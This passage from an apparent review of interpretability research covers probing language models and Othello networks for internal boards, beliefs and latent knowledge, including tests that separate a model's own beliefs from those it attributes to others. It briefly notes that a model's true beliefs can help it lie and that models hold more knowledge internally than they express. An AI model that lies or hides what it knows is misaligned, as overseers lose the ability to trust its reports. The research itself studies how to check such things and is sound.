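| Erase a disc by adding a fixed direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |
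| Recolour a disc in the second half of a game (Nanda and colleagues) | 1.99 | 0.11 |

The boards that legal play cannot reach are the most convincing cases, because no game in the network's training data could have led to one. They also create a deliberate mismatch between the internal board and the game in the input, and the network's predictions follow the internal board. This is good evidence that the state could misrepresent the game, although Harding's own test would start from a natural mistake. A second network, which Li and colleagues trained on human championship games, would suit that test better, since 5.17 per cent of its top predictions were illegal moves.

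Nanda and colleagues explained why the linear probes had failed. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, so the code for a black disc changes with every move. When they trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", accuracy rose to 99.6 per cent. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researchers chose the wrong categories. Nanda and colleagues also doubt that there is always one right choice. For example, if a network that calculates gravity had a neuron whose activation was the square of the distance between two objects, we could call this a non-linear code for distance or a linear code for squared distance, which Newton's law uses.

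They also found that from about the middle of the game, the network often gets all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the whole board. It may be using shortcuts, since late in the game an empty square is more likely to be a legal move. But editing its internal board still changes its predictions at that stage, so it seems to use both the board and something simpler.

Vafa and colleagues later found that a network often produced a wrong board with the right legal moves, which is harder to reconcile with a complete internal board. The editing experiments count only legal moves, so they would miss such errors. But Vafa and colleagues' networks made far more illegal predictions than Li and colleagues', which may explain part of the difference.

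Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that the models learned very similar board features. Yuan and Søgaard consider this much stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier experiments. The similarity makes it less likely that the features are an accident of one network, but it doesn't show what any of the models uses them for.

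### Four conditions for belief

An Othello network represents 64 squares, but a language model might have a state that marks any sentence as true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed four conditions for such a state to count as belief-like, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the state marks statements correctly on subjects where we would expect the model to be right.
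- Coherence: the marks fit together, so that a statement and its negation get opposite marks and a paraphrase gets the same one.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the state works for different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the state, as it would on a belief, to decide what to write.

A probe can easily be accurate by accident. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that classified statements such as "Penguins can fly" as true or false with high accuracy. When Herrmann and Levinstein tested the probes on negated statements, such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. Including some other negated statements in the training did not fix this. The probes had probably found something that was only correlated with truth in the original list.

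To test for use, researchers can push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model then recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain instead of an umbrella, it was probably relying on the mark. The result is harder to interpret than that of an edit to an Othello board, because what a model does with a belief depends on its aims, and a true belief can help it lie as well as speak honestly.

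Herrmann and Levinstein see no need for a separate condition on misrepresentation, since a system that marks sentences as true can mark the wrong ones. But their accuracy condition would exclude a network trained on systematic falsehoods. They considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, but chose accuracy because it is easier to test and better explains a model's success. They also describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement that depends on the methods available. Both choices make sense for measuring beliefs, but less so in a physical definition, because a network doesn't gain beliefs when somebody invents a better probe.

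### Consistency without truth

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find a model's beliefs without training a probe on statements labeled true or false. They looked for a direction in the activations that classifies a statement and its negation consistently, one as true and the other as false. This is attractive because researchers can check consistency without knowing which of the two is true. For example, we know that the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd without knowing which.

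If p(S) is the probability that the probe gives to a statement and p(not S) is the probability it gives to the negation, one suitable penalty is

[p(S) + p(not S) − 1]² + [the smaller of p(S) and p(not S)]²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from passing by giving every statement a probability of one half.

Truth gets a perfect score of zero, but so do other features. The last column of the table shows an arbitrary one, which assigns a plain statement 1 if it is about an animal and 0 otherwise, and assigns its negation the opposite value.

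| Statement | Truth | Arbitrary rule |
|---|---|---|
| Penguins can fly | 0 | 1 |
| Penguins cannot fly | 1 | 0 |
| Paris is the capital of France | 1 | 0 |
| Paris is not the capital of France | 0 | 1 |

The same trick works for any yes-or-no feature of the pair. If the plain statement gets the value v (0 or 1) and its negation gets 1 − v, the two values always sum to 1 and the smaller is always 0. In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved that arbitrary features can pass the consistency test, and supported this with experiments. But a probe can find such a feature only if the network's activations encode it in a form the probe can read, so how often the method goes wrong depends on the network.

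Adding an accuracy requirement would exclude the rule about animals but not "true and easy to verify" or "believed by most Westerners", two of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples. Researchers can measure accuracy only on settled facts, where these features nearly always agree with truth. Requiring that the model use the feature doesn't necessarily help either, since keeping track of what most people believe is useful for predicting what people write.

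### All four conditions in one study

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested language models against all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the models' activations and on single attention heads, the components that move information from one part of a text to another. Large models distinguished true statements from false well, and pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on diverse data found directions that worked consistently across subjects.

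This is better evidence than a high probe score, because the same study found both accuracy and use. The result on uniformity also suggests that some earlier failures came from training probes on narrow sets of statements. But a direction that works across many subjects could still reflect widespread opinion rather than truth. Mendozza and Søgaard claim only that the results fit some philosophical accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism.

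The moderate coherence matters less than it might seem. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) also found little exact coherence, and proposes using the theory of coherent belief as a standard and measuring departures from it. People's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either. A definition would still need a limit on incoherence, and neither paper's results settle what that limit should be.

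### Knowledge that a model doesn't express

The usual test of a language model's factual knowledge uses only its output. The model counts as knowing a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is ___". Fierro, Dhar and colleagues point out in *Defining Knowledge* (2024) that a model may answer "Berlin" to one wording and "Hamburg" to another.

Fierro and colleagues translated five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions on language models. Under one definition, a model knows a fact only if it believes everything that follows logically from it, which no person could do. A looser one requires only the relevant consequences, so a model that knows Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami should also get related facts right, such as where he lives. They also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, and found that the two professions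 preferred different definitions.

Zorik Gekhman and colleagues proposed in 2025 to define a model's knowledge of a fact by how often it ranks right answers above wrong ones. The same definition applies to what the model expresses and to what its internal states contain. In an invented example, the question is the capital of Australia. The right answers are "Canberra" and "Canberra, Australia", and the wrong ones are "Sydney", "Melbourne" and "Perth", which makes six pairs of a right and a wrong answer. If the model's output probabilities are higher for the right answer in three pairs, its expressed knowledge is 0.5. If a score read from its activations ranks the right answer higher in all six, its internal knowledge is 1, even if it usually answers "Sydney".

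Gekhman and colleagues found that models hold more factual knowledge internally than they express. In terms of usable information, a probe can extract more from a model's activations than the model itself does when it produces its output. The extra knowledge is unlikely to be in the probe if the probe is simple and has never seen the question, since it has nowhere to store a fact such as the capital of Australia. A more serious worry is that the probe might detect something that usually accompanies right answers, such as how familiar an answer is.

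### Representing what somebody else believes

A network may also represent things that it doesn't believe. To predict what a thief will do, an AI that guards a diamond might represent what the thief thinks is in the vault. If the thief is usually right, a probe trained on ordinary cases could detect the thief's beliefs instead of the AI's. The beliefs of a simulated expert who almost always agreed with the AI would be even harder to tell apart from the AI's own.

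The problem can arise without any simulated people. If a network acts on the majority of several estimates, a probe might find only one of them. That estimate would usually agree with the majority, like a single sensor in the machine that watches the coin. Other beliefs might not have a separate record. The delivery robot stores the positions of towns but not the distances between them. A probe that subtracted these positions to get a distance would report something the robot could work out, which isn't clearly the same as something it believes.

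Experiments with stories suggest that researchers can sometimes separate these representations. In one story, Maxi puts chocolate in a blue cupboard, and someone moves it to a green one while he is away. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study that gave stories about false beliefs to two language models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Linear probes could read both what the character believed and what was true. Changing the activations along the probes' directions also changed the models' answers, including on tasks not used to train the probes. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports a similar representation of a character's beliefs in a model that processes video.

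Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) found in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* that changing the prompt could disrupt these representations, although editing the activations could correct a model's wrong inferences about what people believe. The method also depends on stories in which the researchers know both where the chocolate is and where Maxi thinks it is. They don't have such answers for a simulated expert who disagrees with the network only about things people don't understand.

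Another reply is that Maxi's belief should affect where the model says he will look, while the model's own belief should affect a much wider range of outputs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) turns a similar idea into a behavioural test. If a model acts as though it has a belief, a single number for the strength of that belief should be enough to predict its answers to many different questions. The test covers screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments.

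This works best for a system that acts on its own behalf. A network that only continues text may have no outputs that express its own view rather than some writer's. Even when a system does act, the way it uses a belief doesn't always show whether the belief is its own or one it attributes to someone else. If it follows a simulated expert's opinion in everything it does, changing that opinion will change all its actions, and it is hard to say why the opinion isn't also the system's own.
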